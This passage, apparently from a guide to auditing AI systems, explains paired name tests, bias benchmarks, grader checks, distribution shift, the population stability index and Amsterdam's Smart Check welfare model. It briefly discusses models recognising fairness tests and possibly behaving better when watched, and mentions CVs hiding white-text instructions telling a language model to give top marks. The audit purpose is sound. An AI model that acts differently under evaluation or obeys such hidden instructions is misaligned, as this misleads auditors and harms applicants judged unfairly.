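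McNemar's test shows whether chance could explain the split. It ignores the 910 CVs with matching decisions. If the tool had no preference, each of the other 90 would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With *b* changes in one direction and *c* in the other, the statistic is

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = 30² / 90 = 10.

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and a value of 10 or more less than 0.2% of the time. The tool very probably favours men, by between 1 and 5 points. That gap may still be small by other standards. If the tool shortlisted 300 of the men's versions and 270 of the women's, the impact ratio would be 0.9, which passes the four-fifths rule.

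The test is useful for any before-and-after comparison on the same cases. OpenAI uses an exact version of it, which is safer when few results change, in its system card for GPT-5.5 Instant, to compare the model with its predecessor on safety tests. (A system card is the document in which a developer describes a new model and the tests it ran.)

The 9% is harder to interpret, because some of those decisions might have changed anyway. To find out how many, the auditor has to submit the same CVs twice with the same name. If 80 of the 1,000 decisions change, 40 in each direction, then most of the 9% is probably noise. Noise doesn't explain the 3-point difference, however, because random changes are as likely to favour women as men.

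Now suppose only five decisions change when the auditor reruns identical CVs. Almost all of the 90 changes must come from the names, including the 30 in which the applicant lost an interview under a man's name. The net difference is still 3 points, but it greatly understates how much the tool reacts to names. For example, the tool may prefer men for engineering jobs and women for nursing jobs, and the two preferences partly cancel out. The auditor should look at each occupation separately.

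Auditors can also find faults in the test by using identical CVs. If the reruns split 60 to 20, something other than the names must have changed between the first run and the second, perhaps the model itself. The auditor should find out what changed before concluding that the tool is biased.

McNemar's test also assumes that the 1,000 pairs are independent. If the auditor made them from 50 CVs and 20 pairs of names, a single odd CV could affect 20 results, and the true uncertainty would be larger than the formula gives.

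### What else a name reveals

Names can indicate more than sex and race. A Dorothy is probably older than a Madison, so an auditor who tests for sex bias by comparing Dorothy with a name common among young men may be measuring age bias. A name also hints at education, income and citizenship, as Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Before a Human Reads the Name*. If a hiring tool marks down a name that is common among poor Black families, the auditor can't tell whether it reacted to race or to class. The applicant loses the interview either way, but the developer needs to know the cause to fix the tool.

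It helps to match names by birth year and social background, and to use many of them. Keita and colleagues used at least 670 full names for each group and put no name on more than 12 CVs. An auditor can also test for class bias directly by keeping the name and changing the neighbourhood.

A model may also miss the clues to a candidate's ethnic group. Keita and colleagues added other clues to the names, such as membership of cultural associations, and asked four models to identify the group. The models recognised the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions at least 98.5% of the time, but the Native American versions only 48% of the time and the white versions 8%, mostly because they answered that they couldn't tell. A test may therefore find no bias against Native Americans only because the model didn't recognise them.

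Removing names from real CVs doesn't remove every clue to an applicant's identity. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites one study in which models made racist decisions based on dialect alone, and another in which nine models could still infer applicants' identity from the prose of anonymised CVs. A developer who responds to a failed paired test by deleting names should run another test with different clues.

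### Results from hiring, lending and medicine

The most careful recent test, reported in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), found very little evidence of bias. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, received 40,726 requests to judge applications for jobs, loans and emergency medical care. The applications differed only in the applicant's name. Each model rated applications from 1 to 5, gave yes-or-no decisions and ranked applications in groups of four. None of the 36 comparisons planned in advance was statistically significant after correction. The gap in shortlisting between Black and white applicants was 0.2 percentage points, well within the range of chance.

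A result like this means little unless the test could have found bias. Vohra and Ravikiran checked by planting artificial disparities in the medical rankings. They measured a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 but couldn't distinguish one of 0.10 from chance, so the models may have small biases that the test missed. They also had only 12 basic applications in each field. The order of the applicants mattered about as much as their race, or more, so an auditor who asks for rankings has to put every group in each position equally often.

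Keita and colleagues found a consistent gap between the salaries that models estimated for men and women. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs, one for each combination of two sexes and six ethnic groups, and planned nearly 1.5 million requests to five mostly older models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini. They prompted each model to act as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior one. For all ten pairings of model and role, the average estimate was 1% to 2.8% higher for men. With GPT-4o-mini as the ordinary recruiter, the difference was $899.

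The applicant's apparent sex explained only part of this gap. The men's CVs also contained words like "decisive" and the women's contained words like "empathetic", because the researchers wanted to imitate how people describe men and women. They used 300 CVs to separate the effect of this wording from that of the name, title and pronouns. The wording mattered in all eight combinations they tested. The name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect in only four, where they accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap. A woman who described herself as decisive would therefore have made up part of the difference.

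Other studies have found that models favour women. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reviews several in which models gave women's CVs higher scores, and suggests that the direction of the bias may depend on how the researchers frame the task. The findings don't necessarily conflict, because a model could recommend more women for interview and still suggest paying them less. An auditor who tested only the shortlisting would miss the difference in suggested pay.

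In medicine, the differences can be much larger. Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with the same clinical facts but a different description of the patient. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for other patients. They also recommended advanced scans more often for people with high incomes. Neither medical guidelines nor clinical reasoning justified the differences.

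Vohra and Ravikiran found no such effect in their medical cases, but they signalled race and sex only through names, while Omar and colleagues stated the patients' characteristics outright. Medical records often state them too, so an auditor of a hospital tool should test both names and explicit descriptions. Bias can also vary by task. In *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of three Chinese models, Qwen recommended transferring uninsured patients more often but rated women as needing less pain medication. A single score for "medical bias" would combine these two findings, so it would not show whether the model was biased about pain medication.

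### Bias that simple prompts miss

Developers often test a model with a short, tidy prompt but sell a product that uses a long, messy one. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks studied the effect of this difference in 2025. According to a summary by Keita and colleagues, they found that simple instructions to avoid bias failed once the prompts included realistic context. The models then favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points in interview rates.

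This is far from the 0.2 points that Vohra and Ravikiran found. The difference may be due to their newer models, but it may also be due to their minimal prompts. An auditor can test whether the prompt matters for a particular product by running the same pairs with a bare prompt and again with the full prompt that customers will use.

Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four copies of an application that differed only in the names, and every model ranked them equally. When asked the purpose of the request, the models identified a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. But they also gave equal ranks to four copies that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the equal ranks don't show that they were hiding a preference. A tie was the sensible answer because the copies were otherwise identical, and it isn't evidence of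 what the models would do with real applicants.

To disguise the test, the researchers gave the models applications of varying quality and rotated the names so that each race appeared equally often at every level. Only 2% of the models' answers to an open question now mentioned a test of fairness. But when the researchers offered a list of possible purposes, the models picked fairness testing for 70% of the disguised requests. They also picked it for 74% of requests in which every applicant had the same race and sex, so the list was prompting that answer. An auditor who wants to know whether a model has recognised a test should ask an open question.

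### What bias benchmarks measure

A benchmark takes much less work than a paired test of a product because the questions already exist. The best-known benchmark for social bias is the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ). A typical item might describe a 25-year-old and a 70-year-old who both asked for help in a computer shop, then ask which of them was bad with computers. The text doesn't include this information, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that names the 70-year-old has relied on a stereotype. Other items supply the missing fact to check that the model uses the evidence instead of answering "unknown" to everything.

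Recent models find the ambiguous questions easy. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, rebuilt ten tests of gender bias at work and gave them to ten models. On BBQ, every model scored within 0.01 of zero, meaning almost no bias. Two of the other tests gave a different picture. One made the model choose between a man and a woman with equal qualifications. The other used sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, to see whether the model assumed that "he" was, say, the engineer. Positive scores favour men or match the stereotype, and negative scores favour women:

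| Model | BBQ | Forced hiring choice | Pronoun test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.00 | −0.62 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.01 | −0.83 | 0.18 |
| Mistral Large | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.00 | Refused | 0.00 |

These models look equally fair on BBQ but differ on other tests. In the hiring test, GPT-5.2 chose the woman roughly four times out of five. Mistral Large showed no preference between candidates but made the most stereotyped assumptions about pronouns. The hiring test had only 12 questions and didn't allow a tie, so it exaggerates the preference that would appear when a recruiter can interview both people. Even so, a BBQ score of zero doesn't rule out a strong preference in hiring.

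The tests also ranked the models differently from most to least biased. Guey and colleagues measured the agreement between rankings with Kendall's *W*, which is 1 if every test puts the models in the same order and close to 0 if the orders are unrelated. For the eight tests that distinguished between the models, *W* was 0.07, no better than chance. With so few models, the study could have missed weak agreement, but agreement didn't improve when the researchers added six older or smaller models that differed more from one another. In *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?*, Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025) also found that widely used methods put the same models in different orders.

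*Bias in Language Models* (2024) tested whether benchmarks predict bias in realistic use. It compared "trick tests", contrived questions designed to provoke a biased answer, with similar measurements on realistic writing tasks. Choosing the least biased model by the trick tests worked no better than choosing at random. A bad score on BBQ is still a good reason to investigate a model, but the CV tool's developer can learn almost nothing about the tool from a good one.

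### What developers report

Anthropic's system card of June 2026 has sections on the BBQ bias benchmark, political even-handedness and election integrity. These are reasonable checks for a general chatbot, but an employer choosing a model to screen CVs would need other evidence.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports one bias test, which is closer to ordinary use. A user introduces themselves as Brian or Ashley and asks for something like a fairy tale. Another model, GPT-4o, then rates whether the answers differ in a way that reflects a harmful stereotype. The test has more than 600 prompts, all chosen because an older model, GPT-4o-mini, often gave biased answers to them. OpenAI considers them about ten times as hard as normal requests, so it divides the result by ten to estimate bias in everyday use.

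That division gives a rough guess about a new model. The prompts are hard for GPT-4o-mini, and GPT-5.6 may have different weaknesses that they don't test. A new model would probably also look better on these prompts even if it were no fairer overall, because the list includes some prompts on which GPT-4o-mini did badly by chance. The test covers only men's and women's names, so it can't reveal racial bias. It can still be used to track progress between versions, but the developer of a CV tool can't cite it as evidence that the tool is fair.

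### Checking automated graders

Counting words is an easy way to grade generated text, but it can mislead. In the study by Keita and colleagues, the models described women with more words about warmth and fewer about taking charge, but they were largely repeating adjectives that the researchers had put in the CVs. The difference shrank sharply when the researchers left those adjectives out of the count.

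People can judge a letter as a whole, but they are too slow to read 100,000 of them, so auditors often use another language model as the grader. Graders have biases too, and *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) describes tests for two of them. One test adds a made-up statistic to the instructions, such as a claim that 85% of people preferred one answer, and counts how often the grader goes along with it. The other adds irrelevant details about one of the answers to see whether they distract the grader. Retraining a grader on counterexamples doesn't fully solve the problem, because it can create the opposite bias, as *OffsetBias* (2024) warns about its own training data.

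The basic check is to have people grade a sample of the same texts without seeing the grader's verdicts. At least two people should grade each text, since a grader can't be expected to agree with people more than they agree with one another. The auditor then has to look beyond the overall rate of agreement. Suppose people and the grader each mark 50 of 1,000 letters as harmful:

| | Grader: harmful | Grader: harmless |
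|---|---|---|
| People: harmful | 20 | 30 |
| People: harmless | 30 | 920 |

They agree on 940 letters, or 94%, which sounds excellent. But the grader missed 30 of the 50 letters that people found harmful. Most of the agreement comes from the many harmless letters, and two graders who each picked 50 letters at random would agree on about 90.5%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.37.

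A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. This grader's kappa is too low for it to decide whether a product passes. OpenAI's system card states that GPT-4o's ratings were consistent with human ratings but gives no figure, so readers can't calculate kappa for it.

In a bias audit, the grader also has to be equally accurate for each group. Suppose the CV tool writes 40 harmful letters to women and 40 to men, and the grader catches 80% of those to women but only 50% of those to men. The audit will report 32 harmful letters to women and 20 to men, a gap created by the grader. The same fault could hide a real gap. The sample that people grade therefore needs enough harmful letters written to each group, and the auditor may have to add extra letters that the grader flagged, along with a random selection of those it passed.

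The auditor can also use a paired test to check the grader for bias. The auditor takes a finished letter, changes only the name and pronouns, and has the grader score both versions. If the version with Laura's name scores lower than the one with Mark's, the grader is biased, and the auditor should hide the names before grading anything else.

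## Checking that test results hold in real use

A CV-screening tool can pass every test on collected or invented CVs and still do badly with the people who apply for the job. This can happen because of distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system was built or tested on and the cases it handles in use. An auditor can't observe real use before release, but can work out which differences to expect, test the system on cases that imitate them, and then have the deployer try it on a small scale.

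### Three ways for cases to change

The inputs in real use can differ from those used to build the system, which statisticians call covariate shift. Suppose a developer builds the CV tool on applications to a London bank, and a hospital in Leeds buys it. The hospital's applicants have qualifications that were rare in the bank's applications, so the tool's scores for them are less reliable.

The base rate can also change, which is called label shift or prior probability shift. For example, a tool for finding mistakes in benefit applications may be moved from a city where 20% of applications contain one to a city where 5% do.

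The relation between the inputs and the outcome can also change, which is called concept shift or concept drift. Amsterdam's welfare model, Smart Check, used the number of addresses an applicant had on file as an input. If a housing shortage forced many honest applicants to move often, a long list of addresses would become weaker evidence that something was wrong with an application, but the model would still give it the same weight.

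An auditor has to work out which kind of change has occurred because the remedies differ. If new kinds of input have appeared, the developer needs training data that includes them. If the base rate has changed, a new cut-off may be enough. If the relationship between inputs and outcomes has changed, the developer needs to train the model on recent outcomes, since more of the old data will only reinforce the outdated relationship.

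### What a lower base rate does

Suppose a system catches 80% of the cases that deserve a flag and wrongly flags 20% of the others. The developer tests it on 1,000 cases, of which half deserve a flag. The deployer then uses it on 1,000 people, of whom 7% do:

| | Test data | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that deserve a flag | 500 | 70 |
| Correct flags (80% of these) | 400 | 56 |
| Other cases | 500 | 930 |
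| Wrong flags (20% of these) | 100 | 186 |
| All flags | 500 | 242 |
| Share of flags that are right | 80% | 23% |

The system still tells the two kinds of case apart as well as before, but it is now used on many more people whom it could wrongly flag. For 80% of its flags to be correct again while it catches the same 56 cases, it could wrongly flag only 14 of the other 930 people, or 1.5% instead of 20%.

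Developers can easily end up with test data in which half the cases are positive. They often use data from past investigations, which caseworkers opened because something already looked suspicious.

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, worked out which fairness measures survive a change in base rates. They assume that deserving and undeserving cases within each group look the same as before, and that only the mix changes. False positive and false negative rates then stay the same, because an auditor calculates each of them within one kind of case. Selection rates and the reliability of flags do not. If *p* is the base rate, TPR the share of deserving cases that the system catches and FPR its false positive rate, then

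selection rate = *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR

share of flags that are right = *p* × TPR / selection rate.

Suppose the system above is equally accurate for two groups, and 30% of each should be flagged. It flags 38% of both. If the base rate in one group then rises to 50%, the system flags 50% of that group but still 38% of the other. The impact ratio falls from 1 to 0.76, below the four-fifths threshold, even though the system hasn't changed and its error rates are still equal for both groups. Asiaee and Aryan prove that a useful system can't keep selection rates equal under two different sets of base rates unless the changes cancel out exactly.

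The first formula can also be used in reverse to estimate the base rate from the share of people the system flags, which a deployer knows long before it knows who should have been flagged. If this system flags 24.2% of applicants, the base rate must be (0.242 − 0.20)/(0.80 − 0.20), or 7%. Asiaee and Aryan use the same principle to estimate fairness in a new population without waiting for outcomes. The estimate is wrong if the cases themselves have changed, and a deployer needs real outcomes for at least some people to find that out.

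### Tests before anyone relies on the system

The easiest check is to split the data by date. Developers usually pick test cases at random, so they come from the same months as the training cases and can't show whether performance changes over time. The auditor should ask for a version trained on cases up to the end of one year and test it on cases from the next. The same approach works for places. If an employer has ten branches, the developer can train on nine and test on the tenth, repeating this until each branch has been the test case once. The ten results give some idea of how far performance could fall at a new branch.

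The auditor should also compare the test data with the people the system is for. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited five years of records from Barcelona Activa, the city's public job agency, where staff search a commercial platform for candidates and send shortlists to employers. The records contained nobody aged 55 or over, although they made up 15.6% of the city's labour force. These people may never have registered, the search may have excluded them, or someone may have cut them from the data. Whatever the reason, a developer who tested a tool on these records would learn nothing about how it treats older applicants.

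The mix of cases can change a fairness result too. Women made up 51.5% of Barcelona Activa's registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, which is not a significant difference. But women's shortlisting rate was 0.76 times men's for full-time jobs and slightly higher than men's for part-time jobs. An employer with only full-time vacancies should therefore expect a worse result for women than the overall figures show. Auditors need results by group for each type of case the deployer will handle, as well as for the whole data set.

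Next, the auditor takes clean test cases, damages them a little more at each step, and records the error rates, because real CVs include blurred scans, missing dates and clumsy translations. Suppose the CV tool misses 10% of well-qualified applicants who send clean files and 30% of those who send poor scans. If 5% of well-qualified applicants under 40 send poor scans and 25% of those over 60 do, the tool will miss 11% of the younger group and 15% of the older one. The error rate for poor scans is the same in both groups, but older applicants send more of them, which creates a gap that tests on clean files could not find.

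Some applicants will also try to fool the system. They might copy every keyword from the job advertisement, or use white text on a white background to hide an instruction for a language model to give the CV top marks. The auditor can add such tricks to the CVs of weak candidates and count how many more of them reach the shortlist. Even if the system passes, applicants will think of tricks that the auditor didn't test.

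In silent running, the system processes live cases, but staff don't see its output and decide as usual. This exposes the system to real inputs without affecting anyone. However, if the system flags an application that the caseworker approved, nobody knows which of them was right. Investigators therefore have to examine some of these disagreements, along with a random sample of the applications that neither flagged, and they shouldn't know who flagged what. Silent running also can't be used to learn how staff will behave once they see the scores.

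A limited pilot can show whether test results hold in real use, because the system's output affects real decisions. Before the pilot starts, the deployer should set an end date, a maximum number of people, and the results that would stop it. Ideally, the deployer assigns applications at random to the new system or the old process, so both handle the same kinds of people in the same months. It also needs a way to undo the harm to anyone affected by the system's mistakes.

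### The population stability index

Auditors and deployers can measure how far the inputs have moved without knowing any outcomes. The most common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which is widely used in credit scoring. The auditor sorts the cases into bins, such as age bands. For each bin, *e* is the expected share of cases, taken from the test data, and *a* is the actual share in the new data:

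PSI = Σ (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a*/*e*).

Suppose half the CVs in the test data came from graduates, but in real use 70% do. Graduates contribute (0.7 − 0.5) × ln(0.7/0.5), or 0.067, to the population stability index, and non-graduates contribute (0.3 − 0.5) × ln(0.3/0.5), or 0.102, for a total of 0.17. By the usual rule of thumb, a value below 0.10 means little change, 0.10 to 0.25 means a moderate change, and anything higher means a change that calls for action.

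These limits don't account for sample size or the number of bins, a criticism that *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) repeats from earlier work. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, recommends a correction that Yurdakul and Naranjo derived. With *n* cases in one sample and *m* in the other, the auditor multiplies the index by *nm*/(*n* + *m*). If nothing has changed, the result will exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time with two bins, or 9.49 with five. For the graduates, two samples of 20 CVs give 10 × 0.17 = 1.7, which chance could easily explain, while two samples of 1,000 give about 85, which is too large for chance to explain.

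The rule of thumb can miss real changes and flag changes that aren't real. In one of Ba's examples, a bank's chatbot receives 5,000 questions a week, and the share about account balances rises from 25% to 33%. The index is 0.036, which counts as "little change", but the corrected figure is about 90. With 100 questions a week in five categories and no real change, the index would exceed 0.10 about 29% of the time. The correction shows only whether a change is real, so someone still has to decide whether it matters.

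Small bins can also distort the index. A bin that grows from 0.1% to 3% of cases adds almost 0.10 by itself, and *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) warns that one such bin can dominate the total and set off a false alarm. If a bin is empty in one sample, the index becomes infinite, so analysts often merge bins until none is empty. Ba prefers a related measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which stays finite because it compares each sample with the average of the two.

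The index also misses changes that matter more than any of these. It usually covers one input at a time, so it can miss changes in how inputs relate to each other. If half the applicants are women and half are graduates both before and after, the index is zero for sex and for education, even if the graduates used to include equal numbers of men and women and are now all men. The index also can't detect concept shift, in which the same details come to predict different outcomes. If the same kinds of people applied with the same details, every index would be zero even if concept shift caused the system to make many more errors.

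### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing its Smart Check model in 2019. Caseworkers were sending suspicious benefit applications to investigators, who could demand bank statements or visit people's homes, and more than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted fewer investigations and a larger share of them to be justified. According to the Pulitzer Center, the city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

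The model was an explainable boosting machine, which lets people see how much each feature adds to a score. It was trained on about 3,400 past investigations and used 15 features, including a person's assets, previous benefits and number of addresses. Sex, nationality and age were left out. Anyone who scored above 0.56 went on to further checks.

The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports later obtained the model from the city. The training data was a poor match for real use, according to its *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. More than half of the past cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. The true base rate was unknown because caseworkers flag some people wrongly and miss others. The city also admitted that the labels were partly subjective.

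To test the first model, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators then re-examined the ones it had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. This was in effect silent running on later data, although re-examining only flagged applications can't find the cases that a model misses. The first model's results for the two nationality groups were:

| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
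|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |

Which group the model treated unfairly depends on which row is used to measure fairness. A flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong, but the model flagged far more non-Dutch applicants, so a larger share of all non-Dutch applicants faced an unwarranted investigation. The city wanted to spread wrongful investigations evenly, so it chose to equalise the second row, the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. It rejected the false discovery rate, the share of flags that were wrong, because it considered this a measure of the model's efficiency that didn't adequately reflect the effect on vulnerable groups.

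Dividing the wrong flags by everyone in each group gives a gap of 4 percentage points, which understates the gap for people who had done nothing wrong. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in this data deserved investigation, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones. When the wrong flags are divided only by the people who did not deserve one, the gap is 18 points.

The gap was even wider between applicants with Western and non-Western nationalities, and the city tried to remove it by reweighting the training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one, and it did the opposite among cases that had not. This weakened the association in the data between traits typical of non-Western applicants and a need for investigation. After retraining, the two groups' shares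 of wrong flags were almost equal, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city didn't try to correct any other bias, and men remained more likely than women to be wrongly flagged.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that the fix might not protect people who belonged to two groups at once, such as women with a migration background. The city went ahead with the live pilot in 2023, and the bias reversed. The reweighted model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men and wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also flagged too many people overall, and the city stopped the project that November.

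### What is known about the cause

The training data did not match real applications, and the pilot flagged too many people. Lighthouse Reports infers that the cut-off was too low and that the city could easily have raised it. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose the scores were accurate for data in which half the cases deserved investigation. If only 7% of real applicants did, someone with a score of 0.56 would have about a 9% chance of deserving investigation, barely above the 7% average. To flag only people with a real chance of 56% or more, the city would have needed a cut-off of about 0.94.

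The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and nobody has established its cause. The lower base rate alone would not produce it. If the reweighted model wrongly flagged equal shares of both groups in data where 60% of non-Dutch and 47% of Dutch applicants deserved investigation, its false positive rate must have been about 1.3 times as high for non-Dutch applicants. With those false positive rates unchanged and a base rate of 7% in both groups, the model would have wrongly flagged a larger share of non-Dutch applicants, but in the pilot it wrongly flagged a larger share of Dutch applicants.

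The reweighting may have overcorrected. If the city tested the fix on the same applications that had exposed the problem, the result may have looked good partly because the model had been fitted to them. The people who applied in 2023 may also have differed from earlier applicants, or investigators may have judged them differently, since the label was subjective.

The result could also be due to chance. The pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications. Suppose half came from women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men and 18.3% of the women, a rate 22% higher. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates would run from about 0.98 to 1.52, so there might have been no difference. Detecting such a gap reliably would take about 2,000 men and 2,000 women. The bias reversed for several groups at once, but these groups contained many of the same people, so the reversals were not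 independent evidence.

### Does closing one gap always widen another?

The impossibility results prove that a system can't equalise every fairness measure when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, but not that every improvement on one measure makes another worse. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes too far when it draws the general lesson from Smart Check that reducing bias by one definition "will always result in increased bias according to another definition".

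The city's own figures provide a counterexample. Suppose a better model halved the wrong flags in both groups and kept all the correct ones. All four gaps would shrink:

| Gap between non-Dutch and Dutch applicants | First model | With half the wrong flags |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18.5 points | 16.5 points |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 4.0 points | 2.0 points |
| False positive rate | 18.0 points | 9.0 points |
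| False discovery rate | 6.3 points | 4.7 points |

Developers face this trade-off when they can't make the model more accurate and only shift its errors from one group to another. This is roughly what happened in Amsterdam, where the gap in false discovery rates grew after the reweighting, as did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. But these results come from one model and one fix. An auditor should not accept "fairness is a trade-off" as an excuse until the developer has tried better data, better features and a different cut-off.

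### Whether the pilot failed

Before the pilot, the city wrote in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and chose applications better than staff did. It promised written instructions and training to stop employees from trusting the model too much.

Accounts of the pilot's outcome conflict. According to the city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, but the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* calls the pilot a failure and the model both biased and ineffective. The pilot's design makes the dispute over effectiveness hard to settle. The Pulitzer Center describes a human reviewing each application alongside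 the model, but Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old process, which left the city no caseworker decisions from the same months for comparison. An auditor would want to know which account is true before accepting either verdict. The evidence on bias does seem inconclusive, given the size of the pilot.

The pilot arguably succeeded as an audit even though the model failed. The first round of tests found a serious bias before the model affected anyone. Within a few months, the pilot showed that the repair had not held, and the city stopped. By contrast, the national government's childcare benefits scandal, in which an algorithm helped to select families, went on for six years and led to false accusations against nearly 35,000 parents. Amsterdam had also measured the bias of its own caseworkers, which few organisations do.

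But the problem could have been found earlier. A second silent run of the reweighted model on new applications could probably have revealed the excess flags and the reversal without sending anyone to an investigator. Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, asked what else the money could have paid for, such as staff to contact people in person. She and her colleagues heard about the pilot only in the month it was due to start.

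The city also never had a pass mark that the pilot could meet. Paul de Koning, who managed it, said that the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge, stopped the project because he could not rule out discrimination with certainty, which no test can do. If the city had chosen a maximum gap beforehand and planned a pilot large enough to measure it, both sides would have had a result to argue about. The council backed Groot Wassink's decision in April 2024. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that it also meant going back to caseworkers with biases of their own. The city promised a report on those biases but has postponed it several times.

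### Monitoring after release

After a system passes its pilot, the system or the people it assesses can still change. At Barcelona Activa, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, and Galdón-Clavell found no record of anyone retraining the platform or trying to reduce the gap. Over the same years, the overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to 9%. That alone would have roughly halved the gap, to a little over 3 points, so something else must have changed too. An audit of the process in 2017 would have produced a very different report from one in 2022.

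Monitoring means measuring the system regularly and comparing the results with those from the audit. The deployer can track the inputs, the distribution of scores, the share of each group that the system selects, and how often staff overrule it without waiting for outcomes. Error rates take longer and require the deployer to keep checking a random sample of people the system did not flag, because otherwise the deployer will never learn whom the system misses. Appeals and complaints are useful, but people who don't know that a system judged them won't complain about it.

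Frequent checks produce false alarms. A weekly test with a 5% false alarm rate has a 93% chance of raising at least one in a year, as Ba calculates, and a deployer that watches 50 inputs will get many more. Correcting for multiple tests and acting only when a change persists both reduce false alarms. Checks can also miss slow drift. If the share of graduates rises by half a point a week, no week will look very different from the last, but after a year the share will be 26 points higher. The deployer should compare each period with the data from the audit as well as with the previous period. Methods that add up small changes over time can also catch slow drift.

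Identifying which inputs have changed takes more data than detecting that something has changed. In Ba's simulations, samples of 500 were enough to detect the shift, but were enough to identify exactly the right categories only 61% of the time, compared with 98% for samples of 5,000.

Monitoring can be neglected when responsibility for it is divided between two organisations. The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale, but, as Galdón-Clavell points out, the deployer has much of the data on who applied and who got through. Good monitoring methods are also scarce. *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that practitioners repeatedly called for guidance at workshops held by the US standards institute NIST in 2025.

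Some events should trigger a new audit even if every monitored figure looks normal:

| Event | Why the old results may not apply | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| The developer retrains the model | Average accuracy can stay the same while decisions about many individuals change | Error rates by group on recent cases, and the share of decisions that differ from the old version |
| The supplier changes the underlying language model | The same score may no longer mean the same thing | The saved test cases, the cut-off and the paired tests |
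| The deployer uses the system on new people | Inputs, base rates and their relation to outcomes may all differ | Everything that depends on the data, starting with silent running |
| Someone changes the cut-off | Every selection rate and error rate changes with it | All group results at the new cut-off, and the stability of cases near it |

The new audit can be smaller than the first. If only the cut-off has changed, the auditor can recalculate most results from stored scores in an afternoon. A new population may take months, because nobody has outcomes for it yet. Changing the instructions that a CV tool sends to its language model can matter as much as replacing the model, so it belongs with the second row.

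The deployer should also decide in advance which monitoring results will trigger an audit, such as an impact ratio below 0.8 for two months in a row, and who can switch the system off in the meantime. The supplier might retrain or replace the model without telling the deployer unless the contract requires it to, so the auditor should look for that clause before release.

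## Who carries out audits and what they are allowed to see

Whether auditors are shown documents such as the supplier's contract depends mostly on their relationship with the organisation they are auditing. An internal auditor is an employee of the organisation, a contracted auditor is an outsider it hires, and an independent auditor is an outsider with no commercial tie to it. People often call contracted auditors independent too, so a buyer told about an "independent audit" should ask who paid for it.

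### Employees, hired firms and outsiders

| | Access | Independence | Skill | Power to act on findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal auditor | Nearly everything, including colleagues | Low, because the employer pays and promotes them | Knows the product, but may share its makers' assumptions | Can get a product changed before release if management agrees |
| Contracted auditor | Whatever the contract allows | Moderate, because they may want to be hired again | Has seen other companies' systems | Can refuse to approve a product, but may have to keep the reasons confidential |
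| Independent auditor | Usually what a customer or applicant can see | High | Often strong in statistics, but knows little about how the product was built | Can publish |
| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | High, though politicians set its budget | Often short of technical staff | Can order changes, impose fines or ban a product |

An internal auditor can ask an engineer why the CV tool's cut-off is 70 and get an answer the same day. But Brundage and colleagues point out that companies may press their safety teams to narrow a review or approve a product early to meet a launch date. Contracted auditors face pressure too, because developers can influence when outsiders assess a model, what they examine and what they publish. Some system cards don't name the outside evaluators.

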